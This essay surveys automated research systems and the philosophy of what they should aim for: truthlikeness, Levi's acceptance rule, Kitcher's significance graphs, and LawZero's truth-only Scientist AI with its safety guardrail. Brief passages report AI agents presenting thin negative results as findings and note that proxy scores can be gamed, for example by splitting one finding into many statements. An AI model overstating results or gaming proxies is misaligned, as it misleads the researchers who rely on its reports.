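# What Automated Research Systems Should Aim For Beyond Truth

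## How automated research systems work and where an objective enters

An automated research system, also called an AI scientist, is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, from choosing a question to writing up the result. The idea predates the language models behind most current systems. In the 1980s, a program called BACON rediscovered well-known physical laws by searching tables of measurements for ratios and products that stayed constant. Later systems run laboratory robots, write and test code, prove theorems and draft papers.

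Not every scientific use of AI counts. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, is the most prominent success of AI in science, yet King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, leaves it out, because people chose its problem, its training data and its measure of success. King, whose group built the first robot scientist, keeps the term for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise their beliefs afterwards. In most of the recent ones the work falls to agents, meaning language models connected to tools and run in a loop. A few systems will come up again:

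- Adam (2009), King's laboratory robot, formed rival hypotheses about yeast genes, picked experiments that would separate them, ran the experiments and adjusted the probability of each hypothesis.
- Eve (2015) screened compounds for possible drugs, using each round of results to pick the next. Chalmers University of Technology has since added language models, and according to Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, the system can now identify questions about brewer's yeast as well as test them.
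- The AI Scientist (2024), from the company Sakana AI, went from a code template to a finished machine-learning paper. Its 2025 version needed no template, and one of the three papers its developers submitted to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold.
- AutoDiscovery (2025) takes a dataset and no question, and looks for results that surprise a language model.
- ScientistTwo (2026) starts from a problem that a human expert supplies and tries to beat the best published method.
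- Station (2026) is a simulated research community in which about six agents pick their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another.

### The research loop

These systems follow much the same loop. They choose a question, propose a hypothesis, test it, decide whether the evidence is good enough to assert it, and report the outcome, which then influences the next question they choose.

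A recent experiment shows the loop in some detail. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave an off-the-shelf coding agent twelve hours on a laptop to get from no topic to a draft paper. The agent had to list at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, look for fields outside computer science where each one removed an obstacle to somebody's judgment, and write at least twelve candidate questions. It threw out or revised candidates whose answer followed from definitions, or whose results nobody could check against public data. Then it scored the rest from 1 to 5 on seven axes and selected by the total of five of them:

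impact + novelty + non-obviousness + generality + unpredictability

The sum did not include feasibility or strength of verification, but the agent had to narrow and re-score any candidate with a feasibility of 2 or less. The first three ideas that came up could score at most 2 for non-obviousness. A different model criticized the top five questions. The agent then ran the study and wrote it up, a reviewer from another model family re-ran the analysis from the records, and the agent revised the paper. All the scores were the agent's own judgments.

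An objective is the quantity or standard that a system uses to rank its options and that others use to judge how well it has done. Fujimura's sum is an objective for choosing among options. It doesn't include truth, and could hardly do so, because the agent adds up the scores before running the study.

Asserting a claim needs a different standard. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, describe DiscoPER, a system that explores datasets without a preset research objective but must put every proposed discovery through a statistical test. Such a test helps to keep out flukes, but not findings that are true and worthless. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, the paper on Station, give an example from research on the inner workings of language models. A list of all the weights and computations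 in a circuit describes its operation accurately, but researchers value it far less than an explanation of how the circuit does its job. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) evaluates how well the evidence supports a claim separately from the claim's value as a discovery.

Then someone, often still a person, decides what to report. Fujimura points out that the developers of the second AI Scientist chose the most promising complete output to submit. Fujimura instead published all five runs of the frozen system. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that the method for selecting results was disclosed for 16 of 24 systems. For the other eight, a reader cannot tell how many attempts it took to produce a good paper.

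Proposing and testing hypotheses also involve choices, but these mostly serve the question already chosen. Limits on what a system may study are separate from its objective, because they exclude some options no matter how highly the objective ranks them. King's design for an AI scientist has a "safety and permissions governor" separate from the part that generates questions, and Fujimura's agent ran a safety check after it had made its choice.

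### Goal-driven and open-ended systems

Whether a system needs an objective for choosing what to investigate depends on how much people have already chosen for it. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-driven if the user must provide a research question along with the data. An open-ended system uses its own measure of promise to generate hypotheses, tests them, and uses the results to propose more. ScientistTwo is goal-driven, and *StatefulDiscovery* says most existing systems are too.

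In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. AutoDiscovery chooses its own questions, but *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) observes that it does so only within datasets that people give it. Station's agents choose directions within a research question that people set. King's scale of autonomy runs from 0 to 5. A system is at level 3 if it works within a predefined question, level 4 if it formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain, and level 5 only if it can identify important problems by itself.

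Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe the loosest arrangement so far in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of commercial coding agents a scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, along with papers, computing tools and a standing instruction to make "real, correct, useful progress" and not stop, but they supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and formal proofs that the researchers expect a full review to take months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they have not yet established how much of the output is new or how much of it anyone will want.

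Even a loose scope influences what a system studies a good deal. Fujimura's thirteen development runs are the best evidence of this. With no field and no selection procedure, the agent listed two candidates, chose a variant of the classical birthday problem and used about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. With the field set to computer science, 7 of 15 candidates in one run concerned compression, storage or caching, which the instructions had rationed for the run itself. Fujimura then dropped the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and the chosen study moved from workflow caches to industrial chemicals in drinking water. These were not controlled comparisons, since other parts of the instructions changed as well. Still, a system with no stated objective seems to take its direction from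 whatever else is in the prompt rather than choose neutrally.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, divided science into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, a scientist specifies a function to optimize by defining the input, the output, and a way to compare the output with the right answer. Solving it may take enormous engineering effort, but the scientist knows from the start what counts as success. The hard problem is to come up with the problem itself, which means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it must respect, and often revising both.

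Their best case is the "discovery" of oxygen in the 1980s by a program called STAHLp, which started from two beliefs of eighteenth-century chemistry. The first was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (mercury oxide) and phlogiston, the inflammable substance that metals supposedly lost on heating. The second was that the calx consists of mercury and a colorless gas. Together, these beliefs imply that the calx is a component of itself. The program detected the circularity and looked for the repair that changed the beliefs least, which was to add oxygen to the first one.

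Lavoisier had to decide for himself that air took part in chemical reactions and that total weight before and after was the quantity to balance. Most chemists on the Continent did not think that air entered into chemical combinations, and chemists did not routinely measure the air around their reactions. STAHLp's designers had settled both points in advance, with two centuries of hindsight. AlphaFold 2, a modern success, shows the same division of labor. Its designers, not the program, chose to set aside the original problem of how a chain of amino acids folds over time and predict only the final shape, which let them use a large amount of sequence data.

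Battleday and Gershman concluded that, for the time being, only humans could solve the hard problem, although they granted that the AI Scientist, then new, was arguably the first system to address it. The distinction is still useful, but the conclusion no longer holds without qualification. All five of Fujimura's reported runs went from formulating a question to a revised paper without research advice from a human, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. Du and Chung gave Station the main questions of three papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for oral presentation, withheld the findings and blocked web access. Station's agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a standard multi-agent coding system. They did worst, at 41.9%, on the task that gave them the most freedom in what to investigate.

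*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that people still choose the problem before they switch the system on. This is no longer true of every current system. The paper's explanation of the general pattern is more convincing: computers need numerical signals, so research with AI drifts toward what people can measure. The paper exempts mathematics, where a proof checker gives a result within seconds.

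Results from late 2026 fit that explanation fairly well. In November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 98% on a later, different set from the same series. They also report that in August 2026 a model from Anthropic proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places all of them, up from a previous best of about 42%. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes the system of that name as fully autonomous once it has a problem. The system improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases.

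Results are much weaker where nobody can check success automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering and proposed research directions close to those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented thin negative results as findings, and the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents used models from before the autumn, and in this field it is often a mistake to treat an old failure as permanent.

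Newer evidence points the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update from the evaluation group METR. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead the research group Epoch AI's capability index, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on its own work. Machines can now pose research questions, but on this evidence they are much worse at judging which questions and answers are worth having.

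### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

One response is to have the system maximize a proxy for worth, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of what people really want. But proxies tend to stop tracking what they stand for once someone or something optimizes them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had agents design programs for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which many variables must each be set to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. They wanted programs that solve large puzzles efficiently. Testing on large puzzles takes a lot of computation, so an obvious proxy is speed on small ones. But a program that is fast with a hundred variables may be very slow with a thousand, and a search that rewards speed on small puzzles can favor such programs, improving the score without getting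 closer to the goal.

A proxy can also fail without anyone exploiting it. In one test, the score was the share of 320-variable puzzles a program solved. The starting program could already solve most puzzles with 453 variables, so the score had little room to improve. After 62 new designs, the search had not progressed beyond 453 variables.

In that case, everyone at least agreed that the goal was to solve larger puzzles. Research in general has no such agreed goal. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes a system that studies navigation in four-legged robots, argues that no one can derive a research direction from the metric being optimized, and that a loop guided only by that metric tends to settle into small refinements of its current best design. The system therefore routes every decision about direction through a stored model of one researcher's taste. This may well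 produce better robots, but it leaves open why the system should use that researcher's taste and what makes the taste good.

Future models may judge such things as well as the best scientists do, but they will still need a standard to judge by. Even if a system could find any truth, someone would have to decide which truths it should find.

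## Why truth alone cannot rank discoveries

Truth would be the simplest standard for a research system, but a designer has to turn it into something the machine can maximize or minimize, and the literal ways of doing so all have an absurd best strategy. In 1896 the philosopher William James gave inquirers two commandments, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" Believing everything would satisfy the first, since it includes believing every truth, and believing nothing would satisfy the second. According to *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), the balance between the two commandments determines how people manage their beliefs.

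### Three literal readings

If aiming for truth means maximizing the number of true statements, a computer could earn an unlimited score by printing provable sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about human inquiry. Treanor (2012) collects the standard examples in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, although he thinks the argument behind them is bad. William Alston remarked that if the only goal were to accumulate truths, people could not do better than memorize telephone directories. Dennis Whitcomb's example is the number of grains of sand on the nearest beach. Michael DePaul compared the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. Most people would call the scientific beliefs better.

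If the system instead maximizes the probability that its assertions are true, its safest assertions are tautologies. "Electrons either are fundamental or they are not" has a probability of 1 whatever physicists discover, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) observes, it is pretty much useless to anyone who wants to know which particles are fundamental.

The remaining option is to minimize error, and the surest way to do that is to stay silent. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, shows how close minimizing error comes to maximizing probability. Suppose exactly one of a question's listed answers is true. Ruling out any answer that might be true risks error, so an inquirer who cares only about avoiding error will rule out none of them and learn nothing. James held that leaving a question open is itself a decision, with "the same risk of losing the truth".

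The natural compromise of accepting any claim that is probable enough, say above 95%, can lead to contradictory beliefs. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a system with a 95% threshold would accept that every ticket will lose and also that one will win. Raising the threshold above 99% avoids the contradiction here, but not in a larger lottery. Levi adds that even with a high enough threshold, the inquirer generally does not accept all the logical consequences of their beliefs, because two claims can each pass the threshold when their combination fails it.

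### Bold claims

Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting theories, thought that the search for probable theories was misguided from the start. A bold theory says more about the world, so there are more ways for it to be wrong. Adding a claim can never make a statement more probable:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A simple measure of how much a hypothesis h says is therefore

content = 1 − P(h)

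If a statement's content is 1 minus its probability, less probable statements have more content. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, "it will rain tomorrow" has a content of 0.7. If the chance of rain with a gale is 0.05, "it will rain tomorrow with a gale" has a content of 0.95. A tautology has a probability of 1 and so a content of 0, which means that ranking by content instead of probability moves it from the top to the bottom.

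Content cannot be the only objective, because a contradiction has probability 0 and therefore the highest content. As Levi points out, an inquirer who wanted only information ought to contradict himself. So the designer has to aim for both content and truth.

This rules out tautologies but not Alston's telephone directory. If any seven-digit number is equally likely to be a given person's, a correct entry has a content of 0.9999999, and a whole directory of correct entries has more. The exact distances between a thousand pairs of sand grains would also have high content, because content measures how much information a statement gives, regardless of whether anyone has a reason to care about it.

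### Closeness to the truth

Popper also believed that most scientific theories are, strictly speaking, false. If so, science can progress toward truth only if some false theories are closer to it than others. The solar system has eight planets, and someone who thinks it has nine is much less wrong than someone who thinks it has nine billion. Some true answers are also better than others, as "between seven and nine" is better than "zero or more". Philosophers call this closeness to truth "truthlikeness" or "verisimilitude".

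Popper's definition sorts everything that follows from a theory into true consequences and false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and more, without any extra false ones, or if A drops some of B's false consequences without losing any true ones. This sounds reasonable, but in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that it never ranks one false theory above another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two steps:

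1. Suppose A and B are both false, and A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. The statement "*a* and *f*" is false and follows from A. It cannot follow from B, because then *a* would too. So A has gained a falsehood along with the truth.
2. Suppose instead that A avoids one of B's false consequences, *g*. Take any false consequence *f* of A. The statement "if *f* then *g*" counts as true in standard logic, because *f* is false, and it follows from B, because *g* does. It cannot follow from A, because A already implies *f* and would then imply *g*. So A has lost a truth along with the falsehood.

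Counting only a theory's true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, is a poor way to measure how close it is to the truth. Any false theory would then improve when someone made it stronger, even with nonsense. "There are nine planets, and all of them consist of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

Later accounts directly measure how close a claim is to the truth. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The distance of a full description from the truth is the number of traits it gets wrong, so "cold, rainy and windy" has a distance of 1 and "cold, dry and still" has a distance of 3. A vaguer claim covers several possible kinds of weather, and one proposal is to average their distances. "Hot and rainy" then has a distance of 0.5. The false claim "hot, rainy and still" has a distance of 1, which puts it closer to the truth than a tautology, at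 1.5. That seems right, since a slightly wrong forecast is more useful than an empty one. But averaging also gives odd results. "Hot or dry" is true and says more than "hot, dry or windy", yet its distance is greater, at 1.5 against about 1.43.

A deeper difficulty is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls framework dependence. Suppose a forecaster describes the same weather by three other traits: whether it is hot, whether heat and rain match (both present or both absent), and whether heat and wind match. The actual day is hot, rainy and windy, so all three hold. "Cold, dry and still" then gets only the heat wrong, while "cold, rainy and windy" gets all three wrong. This reverses the ranking, although the weather and the forecasts are the same.

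One reply is that beliefs are worth more when they use "natural" terms, which fit the world better than others. *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, by Sass, discusses this view, which is the philosopher Theodore Sider's. On this view, it is better to believe that an atom is helium than that it is "hydrium", a word for anything that is hydrogen up to January 1, 2016 or helium after that date. This may well explain what is wrong with the matching traits. It helps much less with trivial truths, because distance in millimeters is a natural enough term to apply to grains of sand.

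Researchers have not agreed on a measure of truthlikeness. Even a perfect measure would only rank theories by how close they come to the truth about a topic someone had already chosen, such as the weather or the number of planets.

### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi, a philosopher who developed a decision theory for beliefs, treated accepting an answer as a gamble in which the inquirer wants both to be right and to be informed. The inquirer keeps a set S of possible answers and rejects the others. The value for truth is 1 if S contains the true answer and 0 if it does not. The value for information is 1 − M(S), where M divides a total of 1 among the possible answers, and M(i) is the amount of information value the inquirer gains by rejecting answer i.

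If truth has weight α and information has weight 1 − α, the expected value of keeping S comes, after rescaling, to

P(S) − q·M(S), where q = (1 − α)/α

The number q is the inquirer's boldness. Levi argues for an α of at least 0.5, so that no error, however informative, is worth more than a truth. This keeps q between 0 and 1. Both P(S) and M(S) are sums over the answers in S, which means the inquirer can consider the answers one at a time and should reject answer i whenever

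P(i) < q·M(i)

Take four equally informative answers, so that each has M = 0.25, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Boldness q | Cut-off (q × 0.25) | Answers to reject | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Second, third and fourth | The first answer is true |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | Fourth | One of the first three is true |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | None | No conclusion yet |

The evidence is the same in every row. As q rises from zero, the inquirer rejects the fourth answer once q passes 0.2, the third at 0.6 and the second at 0.8. At q = 0 the inquirer never concludes anything, as in the silent strategy.

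Boldness can also affect whether anyone runs an experiment. In *Potential Answers*, Olsson (2006) imagines a chemist who wants to know what color a liquid will turn, and who gives red a probability of 0.9, white 0.09 and blue 0.01. If the three colors are equally informative and the chemist's boldness is q = 0.3, the chemist should conclude, without entering the laboratory, that the liquid will turn red. With q = 0.2, the chemist can conclude only that it will turn red or white, and may decide that the experiment is worth doing.

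A programmer could use this repair more easily than the other two, and it handles tautologies and silence well. But someone has to supply q and M, and the evidence does not settle either. Levi acknowledges that M can express an interest in simplicity or explanatory power, but equally a preference for answers that suit a theological or political agenda. He also rejects the assumption that simpler answers are more likely to be true, because nature is uniform in some respects and not in others.

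The choice of M can greatly change the result. Suppose the four probabilities stay the same and q is set at 0.5, but the inquirer prizes the fourth answer for its simplicity and sets M at 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.05. The cut-offs are now 0.15, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.025. The inquirer should reject the third answer, because its probability of 0.15 is below its cut-off, and keep the fourth, even though it is only a third as probable.

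Levi's rule also starts from a question that someone has already asked. The probabilities P and the content shares M each add up to 1 within a question, so a question about the sand on a beach and a question about the cause of a disease would get identical scores if their values of P and M were the same. A system can use the rule to decide when to stop hedging, but not to choose which of those questions to work on.

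Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, proposes a richer aim, which is to find theories with the best balance of virtues such as accuracy, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. He argues that even someone who thinks science aims at truth should accept this aim. Unlike Levi's rule, it bears on which questions matter. Mohammadian cites Felix Kaufmann, who wrote in 1943 that scientists regard a problem as more significant if solving it seems likely to do more for such virtues. But an automated system would also need guidance on how to trade one virtue against another, which Mohammadian sets aside, and on how to judge black-box models produced by machine learning, which he excludes because virtues that suit human theorizing may not apply to them.

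### Do trivial truths contain less truth?

All of this assumes that a trivial truth and an important one are equally good as far as truth goes. Treanor denies that anyone has shown this. He imagines two doors, the first leading to the exact distance between two grains of sand and the second to the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Any inquirer would pick the second. People usually conclude from this that inquirers must want something besides truth.

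If "Affan has a daughter" were behind one door and "Affan has a daughter and a son" behind the other, inquirers would again prefer the second door, but only because there is more truth behind it. The same could be true of the sand and the stars. The sentence about stars has no "and" in it, but it implies that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds consist of molecular hydrogen, and so on. Treanor compares measuring truth by counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs, except that sentences vary in size far more than swigs do.

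He concludes only that the argument from trivial truths fails to refute the idea that truth is the sole goal of inquiry. The point about sentences is clearly right as a warning to designers, because a system rewarded for each true statement could raise its score by splitting one finding into fifty statements.

Hu (2016) makes two replies in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?* The first is that people do not believe everything a sentence contains, so two people can still hold equal numbers of true beliefs of unequal worth. The second seems stronger because it does not require the number of truths to be equal. It compares the belief that oxygen is necessary for combustion with a complete record of how many commas appear on each page of the more than two million books published since 1990. The belief about oxygen may contain several other truths, but it is hard to accept that it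 contains as many as the record does, and it still seems more valuable.

A defender of Treanor could answer that counting beliefs is no better than counting sentences, and that the truth about oxygen is larger. That answer requires a way to measure the size of a truth. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor considers breaking every statement into the smallest possible truths and counting those. He rejects this as wildly speculative, since nobody has shown that ordinary language rests on such truths, and he offers no alternative. Hu notes that counting everything a statement entails does not help either, because every statement entails infinitely many truths. So even if Treanor is right about what inquirers want, a designer cannot yet program a machine to maximize it.

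Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, argues that caring about truth already means caring about significant truths. On his view, someone who would rather know a deep fact about the universe than the number of spoons in a cupboard is showing concern for truth, not adding a second value to it. He compares inquiry to making a map, where an accurate outline of a whole region is better than endless detail about one corner. He also distinguishes this significance from practical use, since even trivia can help in a pub quiz. According to *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023), critics object that ranking truths by significance means giving up the claim that true belief as such is what has value.

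Hu tries to avoid the objection by treating a belief's truth and significance as valuable only in combination. This also avoids a problem that Sass describes. If each trivial truth had even a little value, and these values added up, enough trivial truths would be worth more than a much more interesting one. This is a practical problem for a machine that can produce trivial truths by the billion.

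A research system needs an account of significance, and it makes little difference to the system's design whether significance belongs to the concept of truth or comes from outside it. Pritchard's map comparison shows why truth alone will not provide that account. He grants that physical, political and topographical maps of a region can all be accurate, and people choose among them by what they want to know. Philip Kitcher's account of significance, for example, starts from human interests and purposes.

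### AI that aims only at truth

Some AI designers want a system whose only aim is truth. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns only the probability that it is true, from which others can draw conclusions. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

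LawZero's case for this design is mainly about safety. Developers train today's assistants to please their users, which can lead to flattery and to goals that nobody intended. Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to prevent this:

- Before training, the developers sort the data. Measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that a certain person said a certain thing in a certain context, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it was true. It therefore learns that people write deceptive or self-serving things without learning to imitate them.
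- The training signal depends only on how well the probabilities fit a fixed dataset, and never on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. It thus has no incentive to steer the world toward its own forecasts.

A guardrail withholds predictions that are too dangerous to release. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause an outcome the system's designers have marked as harmful, and compares this with the risk of giving no answer. If the added risk is above a chosen threshold, the system returns no prediction.

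This may be a good way to build a trustworthy source of probabilities, but LawZero itself says that the Predictor "is not really a scientist", that it does not care about moral principles, and that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical testing. A forecast can also affect events even when the predictor is not rewarded for steering them. For example, a published prediction that a bank will fail can help cause the failure. The guardrail may catch such a case, but only if the designers have listed the outcome as a harm.

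Even when a system aims only at truth, people still have to decide what matters. Users decide which statements to submit, and designers decide which outcomes count as harmful. Measuring accuracy also requires deciding how much weight each statement gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard way to score a set of probabilities: take the squared gap between each probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), multiply it by a weight for that statement, and add up the results. With equal weights, becoming more accurate about sand grains counts as much as becoming equally more accurate about cancer. If the developers use a fixed dataset instead of explicit weights, the subjects that appear most often in it will count the most.

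A further objection to any AI that only answers questions is that it depends on what people think to ask, whereas a system that picks its own experiments can look for the most useful evidence. Users will therefore be tempted to connect the Predictor to an agent that chooses the questions. LawZero allows for this, as long as the agency is in explicit code that people can audit. But that code would need an objective, which a probability of truth does not provide.

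In a Fox News interview in April 2023, Elon Musk used similar language for a much less specific plan, saying he would start a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tries to understand the nature of the universe. He suggested that such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. But that argument relies on the AI's interest in people, not on its concern for truth, because a universe without people would contain just as many truths to find.

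## What makes a truth significant

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at significant truth, and that what counts as significant depends on the interests and history of the people doing the science. His opponents think some truths are significant for any inquirer because of how the world is. If they are right, a research system could in principle work out what is worth finding by studying its subject matter alone, whereas on Kitcher's view it also needs information about people.

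### Maps and purposes

Kitcher's main comparison, like Pritchard's, is with maps. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown, 2010) explains his view that a map is useful partly because of what it omits or distorts. An electoral map leaves out roads and rivers, and a subway map may not show north and south accurately. Kitcher sees no reason to believe in an "ideal atlas" that would serve every purpose, because people's purposes are endlessly varied and make competing demands on a map. Only the territory itself, which is not a map, contains enough information for all of them.

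On this view, significance is relative to people, but truth is not. Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, denies that there could be a complete account of nature but holds that accurate representations of it never contradict one another. If two accepted theories conflict, at least one needs correcting. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between shells, contradicted classical electromagnetic theory. Scientists typically treat such a conflict as a reason for more research.

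A truth has practical significance if it helps people do something they want to do. Magnus (2008) gives the example in *Regarding scientific significance* of techniques for increasing the yield of nuclear warheads, which interest people only for military or commercial reasons. A truth has epistemic significance if people want to know it for its own sake. A child who looks up at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* is curious about the animal, not about how fossils help geologists find minerals. Large projects often appeal to several interests at once. Kitcher notes in *The Search for Truth* that public defenses of the Human Genome Project often emphasized medical benefits, while policymakers who favored it talked more in private about economic ones.

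### How a question inherits importance

Most research questions are too narrow to excite many people directly. Kitcher says they inherit significance from other questions, and he draws the connections in what he calls a significance graph. The items in the graph can be questions, claims, instruments, techniques or parts of nature. An arrow from one item to another means the second inherits significance from the first. Each graph represents what people in a field know at a particular time.

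One of Kitcher's own graphs concerns developmental biology. He calls it "extremely partial", and one strand of it has three steps:

1. People want to know how organisms develop.
2. The mechanisms of cell division inherit significance from that question, because organisms develop through cell division.
3. The question of how genes are switched off inherits significance from the mechanisms of cell division.

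Anyone who wonders why a laboratory spends years studying how a cell switches off a gene can trace the work back to a question whose appeal is easier to see.

As Magnus points out, such a graph shows that a question matters but not how much. Ranking the questions requires weights. Kitcher gives none, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a community gives 10 points to understanding development. Cell division inherits half of those points, and gene switching inherits half of cell division's. A fourth question, how cells in an embryo detect their position, inherits 40% of development's points. Now suppose the community also starts to care about treating cancer and gives it 10 points. Cell division inherits half of those, because tumors grow by cell division.

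| What the community cares about | Cell division | Cell position | Gene switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development only | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Development and cancer | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Cancer only | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The new interest in cancer makes gene switching more significant than cell position, although no biological fact has changed and nobody has become more curious about genes. If the community then lost interest in development, cell position would no longer be significant at all.

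The ranking can also change while people's interests stay the same. Magnus draws a graph of syphilis research as it stood before anyone had found the bacterium responsible. Doctors at the time studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might give a clue to the cause and to a treatment. After the discovery, the arrows linking that question to the cause and a treatment disappeared, and the question stopped being important.

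The philosopher Jeremy Simon objected that Kitcher's account implies research stops being science whenever a community loses interest in it. Magnus replies that the account separates important from trivial inquiry, not science from pseudoscience. An epidemiologist who kept collecting syphilis data in the tropics after the discovery would still have been doing science, but the work would have mattered less.

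Not all significance can be inherited, because it has to originate somewhere. Kitcher traces it to practical goals and to what he calls "natural curiosity", an interest in broad questions whose point people expect one another to see, such as what our hominid ancestors were like. He admits that this answer is commonplace and will disappoint anyone hoping for a grand theory.

### Laws, kinds and unity

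The best argument for an objective account is that some truths are useful in almost any inquiry. The conservation of energy applies to engines, stars and digestion, so people who study any of them need it, whereas the distance between two grains of sand helps none of them. A similar argument applies to natural kinds, which are categories such as helium and copper. Someone who learns that a wire is copper can predict its melting point, density and electrical conductivity. An inquirer who sorted metals by owner would have to learn these properties separately for each piece.

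In a passage that Magnus quotes, the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout go further, holding that discovering the truth about the physical or social structure of the world is valuable in itself. On their view, physicists had good reason to look for the Higgs boson even if finding it never leads to anything practical.

Kitcher considers several aims of this kind, including finding the laws of nature, unifying the sciences and discovering fundamental causes. He asks what would be so valuable about achieving each one. He also argues that these aims do not fit much of actual science. A good deal of research has little to do with general laws, and defining the terms of psychology in the vocabulary of physics seems nearly impossible.

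Even where a physical account is possible, it may explain less than another kind of account. Brown reports Kitcher's example of the numbers of male and female births. A physical and chemical history of every birth would not explain a trend in those numbers, but natural selection can. If one sex becomes rare, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren, which pushes the numbers back toward balance. Kitcher (2013) adds in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* that philosophers have tried for sixty years and still have no general account of law, explanation or causation that applies across the sciences.

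A programmer who tried to replace such accounts with a simple count would run into problems. Kitcher objects to ranking a truth by the number of explanations it appears in, because every truth appears in infinitely many possible explanations. The number of further truths it helps people discover is usually infinite too, and Magnus points out that a fact is not important just because it helps somebody catalog trivia. Magnus accepts that one body of knowledge is better than another if it includes everything in the other and more. But rival theories are rarely related in this way, and the rule does not measure how much better the larger body is.

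These arguments count against the existing proposals more than against the idea of objective significance, and they do not undermine the point about conservation of energy. Kitcher could accept that point, because arrows would lead to such a law from nearly every part of a significance graph. A designer who knew nothing about the users' interests would do well to start with such laws. But the law matters because of what inquirers want to do with it, and its generality is little help in choosing between, say, gene switching and cell position.

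### Problems and virtues

The philosopher Larry Laudan looked for significance in the state of scientific theories. He held that science aims at theories that solve problems effectively, and Mohammadian describes the kinds of problem he identified. An empirical problem is a fact that seems odd given a theory and so needs explaining. A conceptual problem is internal if the theory contradicts itself or uses unclear concepts. Mohammadian's example of an unclear concept is the gene, and the work of clarifying it grew into genetics. A conceptual problem is external if the theory contradicts another theory, if the two are implausible together, or if one fails to explain the other when scientists expected it to. Laudan thought his account had a practical advantage, because scientists can tell whether they have solved a problem but not whether they have reached the truth.

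This account is attractive for an automated system because a program can look for contradictions between theories without information about what people are curious about. But a theory could solve a thousand tiny problems and still be worth less than one that solves a single large problem, so the system would also need a measure of each problem's importance, which sorting problems into types does not provide. The account also depends partly on inquirers, since a fact is peculiar only in relation to the theories people hold and what they expect of those theories.

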